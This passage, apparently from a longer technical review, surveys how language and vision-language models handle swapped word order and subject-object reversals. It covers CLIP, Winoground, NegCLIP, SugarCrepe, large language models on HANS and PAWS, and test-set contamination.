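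Moosavi and colleagues added a short analysis to each training sentence rather than training on swapped pairs. The analysis listed up to three verbs, with who acted and what they acted on. For "Someone takes the drink, then holds it", it lists "takes" and "holds", each with "someone" as the one who acts. They did not add analyses to the test sentences.

This raised accuracy on the subject-object swaps from 27.7% to 47.1% for BERT, from 37.0% to 63.3% for XLNet and from 49.1% to 60.9% for RoBERTa. All three models lost about two points on ordinary SWAG questions. The method was less reliable for natural language inference. After similar training on MNLI, BERT's accuracy on the lexical-overlap part of HANS rose from 62.9% to 69.8%, which is within the normal variation between runs, and RoBERTa's fell from 83.3% to 82.1%.

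## Word-swapped captions for models of images and text

Researchers have run similar experiments on models that match images with captions. For a photograph of a horse eating grass, the caption "the grass is eating the horse" is wrong, even though it has the same words as the right one. As with text, standard training rarely requires these models to tell such captions apart, so several teams have added swapped captions to the training data. One team then removed the clues that make a swapped caption look odd even without the image, and measured how much of the improvement remained.

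### How CLIP scores an image against a caption

The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. One part of CLIP turns an image into a vector, and another turns a caption into a vector with the same number of dimensions. The score for the pair is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

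CLIP learns from batches of N images and their N captions. If S_jk is the cosine between image j and caption k, the probability that CLIP gives to the right caption for image j is

p_j = exp(t S_jj) / Σ_k exp(t S_jk)

where t is a scaling factor and the sum runs over all the captions in the batch. The loss is the average of −log p_j, combined with the same calculation for choosing an image for each caption. This is called contrastive training, because the model learns by contrasting the right match with wrong ones.

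CLIP was trained on batches of about 32,000 image-caption pairs, most of them unrelated to each other. The model can usually match a photo of a horse on grass to its caption by picking the one that mentions a horse and grass. Word order would matter only if the same batch contained another caption with the same words in a different order, which must be extremely rare.

CLIP's developers also tried training a model to predict captions word by word. It learned three times more slowly than a model that predicted only each caption's bag of words, and the contrastive method was about four times more efficient than the bag-of-words model.

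In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022), Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues shuffled the words of every caption in a test set from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, to see how much word order matters for matching captions to images. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50.3% of the 5,000 images when the captions were normal and for 34.1% when they were shuffled. BLIP, a similar model, fell from 81.4% to 69.0%. The team calls such losses marginal, which understates CLIP's, but both models could still find many captions without useful word order. *A Fistful of Words* (2021) describes training a contrastive model on bags of words instead of captions. According to Yuksekgonul and colleagues, this did little harm to the model's ability to classify images.

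### Winoground

The first well-known test of swapped captions came from Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*. Four experts put together 400 items by hand, each with two images and two captions that contain the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model scores all four combinations of image and caption, and there are three ways to count the results:

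- The text score counts an item as correct if the model prefers the right caption for both images.
- The image score counts it as correct if the model prefers the right image for both captions.
- The group score requires both.

Random scoring would give 25% on each of the first two measures, since each requires two correct comparisons. The group score requires both correct combinations to score higher than both incorrect ones, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible rankings, so chance is 16.7%.

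| | Text score (%) | Image score (%) | Group score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| UNITER (large) | 38.0 | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| VinVL | 37.8 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| FLAVA | 32.3 | 20.5 | 14.3 |
| CLIP | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| LXMERT | 19.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

None of the models that Thrush and colleagues tested beat chance on the image or group score. A model that ignored word order entirely would get 0% on all three measures, because it would give both captions the same score. The models were therefore sensitive to word order, but they matched captions to images little better than chance.

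The image scores are probably below chance because the choice of image affects how a model rates an image-caption pair much more than word order does. If one image fits the words "plants" and "lightbulb" better, the model rates it higher for both captions and gets the item wrong.

Some items are hard for other reasons. Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, sorted all 400 items and found only 171 that directly test whether a model understands how the words combine. One item requires reading the French words for "hot" and "cold", and another requires knowing that lizards are cold-blooded. In 38 items, an important detail is small, blurred or otherwise hard to see, and CLIP's image score on these was 0%. Other items are too easy because the swap changes a word's meaning, as with "banana split", rather than the relation between two things.

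These problems explain little of CLIP's overall failure. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports a CLIP group score of 9.4% on the 171 items and 8.8% on all 400.

Diwan and colleagues also had models search all 800 Winoground images for the one that matched each caption. CLIP placed the right image in its top ten for 81% of the captions, but LXMERT did so for only 27%. CLIP could find images with the right content but could not pick out the one with the right arrangement. LXMERT often failed to find the right content, so its low Winoground scores are weak evidence about word order.

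The problem may lie more in how the model compares captions with images than in the caption vectors themselves. Diwan and colleagues reworded the captions so that the two in each item no longer had the same words. The two captions' vectors were then easy to tell apart, but the models still failed to match the captions with the images. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion.

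### ARO and NegCLIP

Winoground's 400 items are too few and too varied to reveal much about particular kinds of swap. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a much larger test, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), mostly from an existing set of photographs with labelled objects. It has 23,937 choices between captions such as "the dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog", and 28,748 in which two adjectives are swapped. Chance is 50% on both. In two further tests, the model must pick the original caption from five versions with different word orders, so chance is 20%.

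The team then fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with swapped captions and called the result NegCLIP. A program exchanged two nouns, adjectives, adverbs or phrases in each caption. For example, "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" became "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water". Each batch included the swapped captions as extra wrong answers, along with images similar to those already in the batch.

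This directly rewards the model for using word order. A model that ignored word order would give a caption and its swapped version the same score, so it could never assign the right caption a probability above one half. Its loss for choosing a caption would therefore be at least log 2, or about 0.69, however well it recognised the objects.

For comparison, the team also fine-tuned CLIP on COCO without the swapped captions and similar images:

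| Test | CLIP (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | NegCLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 59 | 63 | 81 |
| ARO, adjectives | 62 | 65 | 71 |
| Original word order, COCO | 46 | 36 | 86 |
| Original word order, Flickr30k | 59 | 50 | 91 |
| Classifying images, ImageNet | 75 | 74 | 72 |
| Finding the caption, COCO | 50 | 59 | 56 |
| Finding the caption, Flickr30k | 78 | 83 | 79 |

NegCLIP improves greatly on ARO and scores only two to four points lower than ordinary fine-tuning on the other tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning made CLIP worse at picking the caption with the original word order, as one would expect if learning to tell the right caption from unrelated ones does not reward attention to word order. Each result comes from a single training run.

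NegCLIP's 81% on relations is an average that gives 48 relations equal weight. Two of them, "to the left of" and "to the right of", make up 15,482 of the 23,937 test cases, and NegCLIP scored 50% on both. Its accuracy across all test cases can therefore be at most about 68%.

NegCLIP's accuracy rose from 47% to 99% on "wearing" and from 52% to 86% on "on", where a swap often produces nonsense such as a shirt wearing a man. On "behind", where both orders usually make sense, it fell from 56% to 29%. This suggests that NegCLIP partly learned to reject absurd captions. However, the other models also scored close to 50% on left and right, so these relations may be hard to learn.

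### Captions that give themselves away

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this suspicion in *SugarCrepe*. They used two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks its grammar. Each model chose the better of the two captions by its own measure, without access to the image. On nine of ten tasks from ARO and two similar benchmarks, at least one of the text-only models beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

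The team then built SugarCrepe, a test with 7,512 examples, 912 of them swaps. They had ChatGPT write the incorrect captions, with instructions to make them sensible and grammatical, and people removed any that still fitted the image. For the caption "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant", swapping words by rule might produce a caption in which the fence stands behind the woman and looks at the elephant. In ChatGPT's version, an elephant stands behind the fence and looks at the woman.

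Finally, a program compared the two captions in each pair for plausibility and grammar, and discarded examples until the wrong caption scored higher as often as the right one. The two text-only models then scored between 49% and 50%, so a model could no longer improve its average by choosing the more plausible or grammatical caption.

Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with different kinds of wrong caption and tested it on two sets of swaps, one made by a rule and one from SugarCrepe:

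| Wrong captions added to training | Rule-made swaps (%) | SugarCrepe swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Swapped words | 94.5 | 76.2 |
| Replaced words | 90.0 | 74.9 |
| Added "no" or "not" | 68.9 | 70.3 |
| People, for comparison | 100 | 99.5 |

Training on swaps improved accuracy by 25.7 points on the rule-made swaps but only 5.4 points on SugarCrepe. For a smaller model trained from scratch, the gains were 32.3 and 8.0 points. CLIP trained without wrong captions did slightly better on SugarCrepe's swaps than on the rule-made ones, so SugarCrepe's swaps are not harder in general. Hsieh and colleagues give the most likely explanation, which is that much of the larger gain came from learning to recognise badly formed or implausible captions.

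The model trained on replaced words had no examples of swaps, yet it improved by 21 points on the rule-made ones. On SugarCrepe's swaps it scored only 1.3 points below the model trained on swaps, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 912 examples. The remaining gain may therefore come from learning to notice small changes of any kind, rather than from learning about word order.

This comparison let Hsieh and colleagues estimate how much of an improvement disappears when such a shortcut stops working. That estimate was missing from the evidence on text, where Kim and colleagues showed only that one was available in their passive reversals.

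Their result applies most directly to datasets where a rule makes the swaps and gives them all the same label, such as NegCLIP's captions and the inverted sentences of Min and colleagues. It may apply less to PAWS, where people corrected the swaps and labelled some as paraphrases. The models also differ, since BERT processes both sentences together, while CLIP turns the image and the caption into separate vectors.

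### Rewarding the right caption in other words

SugarCrepe pairs each image with one right and one wrong caption, so a model can still do well by rejecting any caption that seems altered. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024) adds a second right caption in different words, and a model must rank both right captions above the wrong one. Random rankings would succeed a third of the time. A model that has learned to reject altered captions might fail this test by rejecting the reworded caption as well.

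*The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) uses a similar test and questions whether models trained on altered captions understand what the changes mean. In *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026), methods that train on specially made wrong captions also do substantially worse on SugarCrepe++. The same problem appeared in text with HANS, where training on non-entailed pairs made BERT reject some entailed ones.

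*No Hard Negatives Required* proposes a training method that uses no such captions. It also reports that FG-CLIP, another model of this type, scored 95.9% on SugarCrepe's replaced objects but only 69.9% on its swaps. The swap score is about the same as CLIP's after ordinary fine-tuning on COCO.

*Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* raises the further concern that many of these methods train on COCO, which supplies SugarCrepe's images and captions. Familiar material could raise their scores, but it cannot explain the differences that Hsieh and colleagues found between kinds of fine-tuning, because all of their models were trained on COCO.

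### Recent models

Newer models that encode images and captions separately have made modest progress on Winoground. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* reports that the largest version of SigLIP 2 had a group score of 13.3%, still below chance. Its method raised this to 14.8% without further training. On the 171 items that directly test how words combine, the score rose from 15.2% to 18.1%. This means the model got 31 items right, compared with about 28 expected from guessing.

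*Test-Time Matching* (2025) reports record scores on Winoground. Its method matches all the images and captions in a group at once and trains the model further on its own matches. Some of the improvement comes from using the one-to-one pairing of images and captions, information that is not available when a model scores a single caption.

Multimodal language models, which can answer written questions about images, do better in some cases. *CompoSET* (2026) tests them on captions that differ by a single edit, which need not be a swap:

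| Model | Choosing the caption (%) | Choosing the image (%) | Group score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 47.0 | 42.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.5 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.5 | 16.0 | 12.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's group score is about three times that of the best model with separate encoders. Some errors were unrelated to the captions, because the models tended to choose the option in a certain position. The test presented the options in both orders to allow for this. Stronger models than these three were available by October 2026, so the scores probably understate what current systems can do.

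## Large language models on swapped pairs

Large language models can judge sentence pairs from a written instruction alone, so the gaps in QQP and MNLI affect them less directly than they affected earlier models. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers tested such models on HANS and PAWS with an instruction alone, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning. The best models handled reordered words in HANS almost perfectly, but they still made many errors on other HANS sentences and on PAWS. The tested models all date from early 2025 or before, and the much stronger models available by October 2026 may score quite differently.

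### Instructions without examples

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, give the most detailed results. They tested eight language models on 3,000 examples for each of the three HANS heuristics, half of them entailed, and on 3,000 ordinary examples from MNLI. These are the results for seven of the models when the prompt contained only an instruction:

| Model | MNLI (%) | Words overlap, entailed (%) | Unbroken stretch, entailed (%) | Grammatical unit, entailed (%) | Words overlap, not entailed (%) | Unbroken stretch, not entailed (%) | Grammatical unit, not entailed (%) |
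|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 96.7 | 95.8 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 81.3 | 88.6 | 77.9 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.7 | 69.5 | 58.6 | 67.5 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.4 | 53.9 | 57.9 | 48.8 | 96.2 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.1 | 76.9 | 72.8 | 60.6 | 40.0 | 46.4 | 25.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.3 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 95.9 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
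| Llama 2 70B | 57.7 | 66.9 | 61.6 | 77.8 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 |

GPT-4 made no errors on the non-entailed examples with overlapping words in HANS, which include the subject-object swaps and passives. BERT, trained on MNLI, had failed on nearly all of these examples. The errors GPT-4 did make were mostly on hypotheses copied from the premise without reordering.

Gemini-Pro shows the same contrast more strongly. In one error, the premise was "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis was that the professor recommended the bankers. Gemini-Pro's output described the two sentences as "syntactically identical" and gave the label "entailment". It had matched the last five words and did not account for the subject of the premise, the manager.

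Mistral scored 96.2% on non-entailed examples with overlapping words, close to GPT-4's score, but it also rejected almost half of the entailed hypotheses, so its accuracy on non-entailed examples alone would be misleading. Llama 2 13B had the opposite problem. It accepted nearly every hypothesis copied from the premise without reordering, much as BERT did.

The Llama 2 results are also hard to interpret because these models could barely do the task. They scored between 42% and 58% on MNLI, where guessing among the three labels would score about 33%, so some of their errors on HANS probably have little to do with word overlap.

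### Adding examples or step-by-step reasoning

Yuan and colleagues found that adding three random MNLI examples to the prompt made several models rely more on word overlap. On examples with overlapping words, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 69.5% to 93.3% when the hypothesis was entailed but fell from 83.8% to 38.7% when it was not. Llama 2 70B scored 100.0% when the hypothesis was entailed and 3.6% when it was not. ChatGLM3-6B labelled every HANS example "entailment".

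This was hard to see from MNLI accuracy, which rose by five points for GPT-3.5 and stayed the same for Llama 2 70B. Three random examples are unlikely to include a non-entailed pair with matching words, so they show the task's format but not this exception. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed on overlapping words and rose from 80.0% to 92.0% on non-entailed grammatical units.

In another version of the prompt, the models had to reason step by step before answering. Yuan and colleagues conclude that this "notably reduces shortcut reliance". Their tests also cover other shortcuts, such as negation words, but for overlapping words the results are mixed. The table gives the separation (0 for guessing, 100 for perfect answers), without examples in the prompt:

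| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97 | 94 |
| Gemini-Pro | 79 | 63 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53 | 53 |
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 71 |
| Llama 2 7B | 17 | 17 |
| Llama 2 13B | 41 | 34 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8 | 44 |

Only Mistral and Llama 2 70B clearly became better at telling entailed examples from non-entailed ones. Llama 2 13B's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 74.6% on non-entailed examples but fell from 99.0% to 59.7% on entailed ones.

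### Explanations for every label

Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, tested newer models on HANS and PAWS. Each prompt contained eight labelled examples from standard data, SNLI for HANS and QQP for PAWS. Their new method also gave a reason for each possible label in every example. One example asks whether "How can I be like Sheldon Cooper?" and "How do I become like Sheldon Cooper?" mean the same. The reason for "yes" is that both ask how to emulate the character, and the reason for "no" is that one asks about a possibility and the other about a process. The model had to write a reason for each possible label of the test pair, then choose the label with the best reason.

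The figures are averages over four sets of examples, each with up to 500 test pairs:

| Model | HANS, labels only (%) | HANS, reasons for all labels (%) | PAWS, labels only (%) | PAWS, reasons for all labels (%) | QQP, labels only (%) | QQP, reasons for all labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1 | 88.9 | 65.2 | 70.9 | 83.7 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.9 | 88.4 | 65.2 | 69.8 | 83.0 | 80.7 |
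| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.1 | 85.4 | 58.1 | 66.4 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | 81.0 | 84.5 | 69.5 | 75.9 | 81.1 | 70.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 74.7 | 81.7 | 48.6 | 42.0 | 74.3 | 74.2 |

The PAWS scores are surprisingly low. The prompt is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, so the test pairs presumably come from the Quora part of PAWS, where about 70% of pairs are non-paraphrases. Always answering "no" would then have beaten GPT-4o when it was given ordinary examples and roughly matched it when it was given reasons. Noisy labels cannot explain the low scores, because annotators agreed closely on the Quora pairs.

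Even so, GPT-4o did far better than BERT trained on QQP, which recognised at most 8% of the non-paraphrases. Honda and Oka report only overall accuracy, but given the share of paraphrases in PAWS, GPT-4o must have recognised about half of the non-paraphrases to reach 65.2%, even if it got every paraphrase right. By the same calculation, its separation on PAWS is at most about 52. On HANS, where half of the examples are entailed, its accuracy of 88.1% means a separation of about 76.

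The missing split also makes it hard to tell why the reasons helped on PAWS. GPT-4o and Phi-4 gained about six points there but lost five and ten points on QQP. They may have become better at spotting meaningful swaps, or they may have answered "no" more often, which raises the score when most pairs are non-paraphrases. On HANS, rejecting more pairs at random would not raise the score on average, so Gemini 2.0 Flash's gain of 12 points is better evidence of improvement.

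Honda and Oka also tried an earlier method that gives a reason only for the correct label. It slightly lowered all five models' average PAWS scores, although the changes were within the variation between sets of examples. The new method's longer prompts and answers made each GPT-4o query nearly five times as expensive.

Better examples helped about as much as better explanations. When a program selected QQP examples similar to each test pair, GPT-4o scored 72.3% on PAWS and Phi-4 scored 75.1%. This method requires a large collection of labelled pairs. None of the prompts included swapped pairs as examples, so the experiment does not show how much a few would help.

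### Fine-tuning on a thousand examples

Fine-tuning can bring the overlap heuristic back, or at least fail to remove it. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 MNLI examples and tested them on all 30,000 examples in HANS. They merged neutral and contradiction into one label.

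If the 1,000 examples were a random sample, McCoy and colleagues' counts imply that the sample would contain on average five or six entailed pairs whose words all match, and fewer than one such non-entailed pair. There is about an even chance that it contained no counterexamples.

Gao and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with two methods that state the rule in words. In the first, each training example begins with an instruction not to infer entailment just because the words match. In the second, the model also sees each example with a misleading instruction, which tells it to rely on matching words. Training minimises

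L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

where L₀ is the loss on the ordinary example, L₊ the loss with the correct instruction and L₋ the loss with the misleading one. The minus sign means that training makes the correct answer less likely after the misleading instruction. The constants λ and γ control how much the instructions matter, and γ was 0.1. None of the instructions appeared in the test:

| Model | Training | MNLI (%) | HANS, entailed (%) | HANS, not entailed (%) | Separation |
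|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 92.0 | 99.9 | 39.2 | 39.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct instruction | 91.7 | 98.9 | 42.3 | 41.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both instructions | 91.5 | 98.7 | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 92.8 | 99.2 | 45.1 | 44.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct instruction | 92.8 | 99.5 | 43.4 | 42.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Both instructions | 92.9 | 99.0 | 50.3 | 49.3 |

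After ordinary fine-tuning, both models accepted more than half of the false hypotheses, despite scoring at least 92% on MNLI. An overall HANS score of about 70% would not have shown how one-sided their errors were. These much larger models did no better than RoBERTa, which scored 48.2% on the same non-entailed examples in experiments by Rajaee and colleagues. However, RoBERTa had trained on all of MNLI, including its few hundred counterexamples.

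Stating the correct rule made little difference. Using both instructions raised accuracy on the non-entailed examples by 8.3 points for Llama and 5.2 for Qwen, and lowered it only slightly on the entailed ones. The gain is modest given that the instructions name all three HANS heuristics. Gao and colleagues do not report how much the HANS scores varied between training runs, and for BERT that variation was large.

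The results do not show whether fine-tuning created the shortcut, because there are no HANS scores for the two models before fine-tuning. But knowledge of grammar from pre-training did not prevent it, and Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, which examined four language models' internal representations of sentences. The similarity of two sentences' representations depended on their grammatical structure, not on whether the same person acted in both, whereas people's judgments of similarity did depend on who did what. Some attention heads nevertheless captured these roles reliably. A model may therefore have the information without giving it much weight, which is close to Min and McCoy's "missed connection" explanation for BERT.

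### Supplying the meaning as a graph

If a model gives too little weight to who did what, stating the roles explicitly might help. Min, Yang and Wein (2025) did this in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* with Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), the kind of meaning graph that *Sentence Smith* edits to swap roles. In the graph of "The judge advised the scientist", one link marks the judge as the adviser and another marks the scientist as the person advised.

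They gave GPT-4o the sentences, the graphs or both, and asked for a yes-or-no answer without showing it any examples:

| Input | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 91 | 82 |
| Sentences and graphs | 75 | 87 |
| Graphs | 68 | 70 |

Adding the graphs made GPT-4o answer "no" to 1,759 more HANS examples. Its accuracy rose by about five points, or 1,500 examples, so most of the extra "no" answers must have been correct. On MNLI, it answered "no" to 2,274 more examples, but its accuracy fell by 16 points, so about 1,900 of those answers must have been wrong.

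The difference probably comes from the two datasets. In HANS, the sentences in a pair use the same words, so a difference between their graphs often reflects a real difference in meaning. In MNLI, the graphs can differ just because the wording does. For example, one premise is that everything you're looking for is available at a shopping mall, and its hypothesis is that everything can be found there, but their graphs have a similarity score of only 27.7 out of 100. Min, Yang and Wein conclude that the graphs exaggerate small differences rather than helping GPT-4o to reason about meaning.

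The researchers also fine-tuned BERT on MNLI with graphs. With only graphs, BERT answered "entailment" for 98.3% of the HANS examples, compared with 94.7% with only sentences. The graphs contain short labels for people and things, such as "j" for a judge, and many of the premise's labels appear again in the hypothesis. BERT may have learned a new shortcut, treating matching labels as a sign of entailment, although the researchers did not test this directly. With both sentences and graphs, BERT made the opposite error, rejecting entailment for about 87% of the HANS examples. Its accuracy was 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

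GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS here, compared with 88% in Honda and Oka's experiment, which used the same kind of model and the same test. The two studies used different prompts, answer options and test samples. Small differences between models from separate studies therefore mean little.

### Metaphors and natural wording

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, looked at overlap in a different kind of inference pair, one that contains metaphors. They tested seven language models on these pairs, then had another model, Command R+, rewrite the metaphorical sentences in literal language. Rewriting usually made the premise and hypothesis less alike.

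They measured this with the Levenshtein distance, the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 72B, the best model on average, with a prompt that explained the task step by step:

| Dataset | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, rewritten (%) | Distance, original | Distance, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
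| Figurative-NLI | 95.4 | 88.6 | 6.1 | 24.2 |
| IMPLI | 95.0 | 87.6 | 12.4 | 35.2 |
| FLUTE | 87.5 | 86.7 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2 | 80.6 | 27.3 | 36.3 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5 | 88.6 | 101.4 | 108.4 |

Accuracy was highest on the two datasets with the most similar sentences, and it fell on every dataset after rewriting. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that overlap and sentence length affect performance more than metaphor does.

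This is not the overlap heuristic, however. A model that followed the heuristic would do badly on non-entailed pairs with high overlap. IMPLI contains many such pairs, because its annotators changed the meaning of a sentence while keeping as many of its words as possible, but Qwen still scored 95.0%.

In one FLUTE example, the premise is "Came the Spring with all its blunder", and the hypothesis replaces "blunder" with "splendor". Qwen correctly rejected this hypothesis, but wrongly accepted it when Command R+ rewrote it to say that spring arrived with its full beauty. Qwen's error here came from too little overlap rather than too much, since it had caught the change in meaning when only one word differed.

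Other evidence weakens even the general link between overlap and accuracy. On Fig-QA, rewriting reduced the overlap but improved the scores of all four smaller models. Llama 3 8B's score, for example, rose from 76.2% to 81.6%. Some rewritten sentences also had the wrong label. In one premise, a woman was Chanel's muse, and in the rewritten version she worked as a model for Chanel. That does not imply she was a muse, but the label was still "entailment", so Qwen's correct answer counted as an error. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri do not say how many errors were of this kind.

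Levenshtein distance also differs from lexical overlap, because two sentences about flights with the cities exchanged contain the same words but have a large distance between them. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether language models can handle swaps in natural text.

### Paraphrases in other languages

Scores on translated versions of PAWS are mostly modest, at least for small models. *Evaluating Compact LLMs for Zero-Shot Iberian Language Tasks on End-User Devices* (2025) reports results without examples in the prompt. Mistral 7B scored highest in Spanish, with 68.9%, and Mistral Small 3, which has 24 billion parameters, scored highest in Catalan (70.6%) and Galician (67.8%). If the label proportions match the English Wikipedia pairs, always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 55%. Multilingual BERT reached 86.0% in Spanish after training on the English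 PAWS pairs, so training on the same kind of pair mattered more here than model size.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) compared larger models on PAWS-X and reports that PaLM 2 did better than the GPT models in every language, and that accuracy was highest in English and lower in languages that do not use the Latin script. There is a similar gap in *Beyond BLEU* (2026), where a metric that uses Qwen 2.5 32B to compare texts through questions and answers ranked a true paraphrase above a non-paraphrase 87.5% of the time in English and 79.0% in Korean.

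High scores for large models may have another explanation, which *MEGAVERSE* also mentions: the models may have seen the test set before.

### Contamination

Contamination means that test examples were part of a model's training data. PAWS, PAWS-X and HANS have been public since 2019, and developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text. A model trained on a test pair and its label can answer from memory, so a correct answer no longer shows that it compared the two sentences, which is what a swapped pair is meant to test.

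Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, looked for signs of contamination in seven open models. They used the order of the examples in the published file. A model that was not trained on the file should assign this order no higher probability than a random one. They compared the original order with 768 random orders, so such a model would rank the original as most probable about once in 769 tries, or 0.13% of the time.

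This test indicated that PAWS-X was in the training data of six of the seven models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2. The exception was Aya 23 8B. The test had also indicated this for three earlier models. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) still cites these results as its evidence on PAWS-X.

The test has two weaknesses. It can detect that a model was trained on a dataset but not how much of it the model memorised, as Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes that the order of the examples carries no information. If a file keeps related examples together, a model might assign that order a higher probability even if it was never trained on the file. The test flagged 45 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset, so either contamination is almost universal or some of these are false alarms.

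Developers can introduce the same data deliberately through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests. They often rewrite existing labelled datasets as instructions, as in the FLAN and T0 collections. If a collection includes the PAWS training pairs, the model has been trained on swaps made by the same program as the test pairs. This training is legitimate, but it would make a good PAWS score as hard to interpret as BERT's score after augmentation.

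PAWS has a further problem because many of its sentences come from Wikipedia. A language model's training data probably included the original sentences, or at least the facts in them. If the model can classify one sentence as true and its swapped partner as false, it can label the pair "not a paraphrase" without comparing their meanings. That label would usually be correct, since most of the Wikipedia swaps are non-paraphrases.

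Two changes to the tests would make these explanations easier to tell apart. Researchers could replace the names in both sentences of a PAWS pair with invented ones. The correct label would stay the same, so a large drop in accuracy would suggest that the model had relied on memory or background knowledge. For HANS, they could write new templates, since new nouns and verbs alone would not help if a model had learned the old ones.

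Contamination mainly casts doubt on high scores. GPT-4's perfect score on non-entailed HANS examples with overlapping words could partly reflect the presence of this public dataset in its training data. However, its much lower score on HANS examples whose hypothesis copies a stretch of the premise suggests that it had not simply memorised the dataset. Contamination is less of a concern for GPT-4o's 65.2% on PAWS, because any earlier exposure to those pairs evidently did not help it much.

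### Scale, instruction tuning and swapped examples

Performance does not consistently improve or worsen with model size. Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts when they answer directly. In the Llama 2 family, however, the middle-sized model had the highest separation on overlapping words and the largest had the lowest. GPT-4 did far better than all the Llama 2 models, but it differs from them in training data and methods as well as size. Among BERT's relatives, larger models clearly did better on HANS after the same training on MNLI.

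The effect of instruction tuning is equally hard to assess, because none of these studies compares a model's HANS or PAWS scores before and after it. Instruction tuning probably helps a model understand what the task requires, which the weaker Llama 2 models seemed not to do. The studies also don't measure the effect of adding swapped pairs to a language model's prompt or training data.

The three-version comparison described earlier for other text tasks would also suit instruction tuning, if each version started from the same pre-trained model. Researchers could then test all three on newly written swaps, which would not be in any version's training data, and report accuracy separately for each label.
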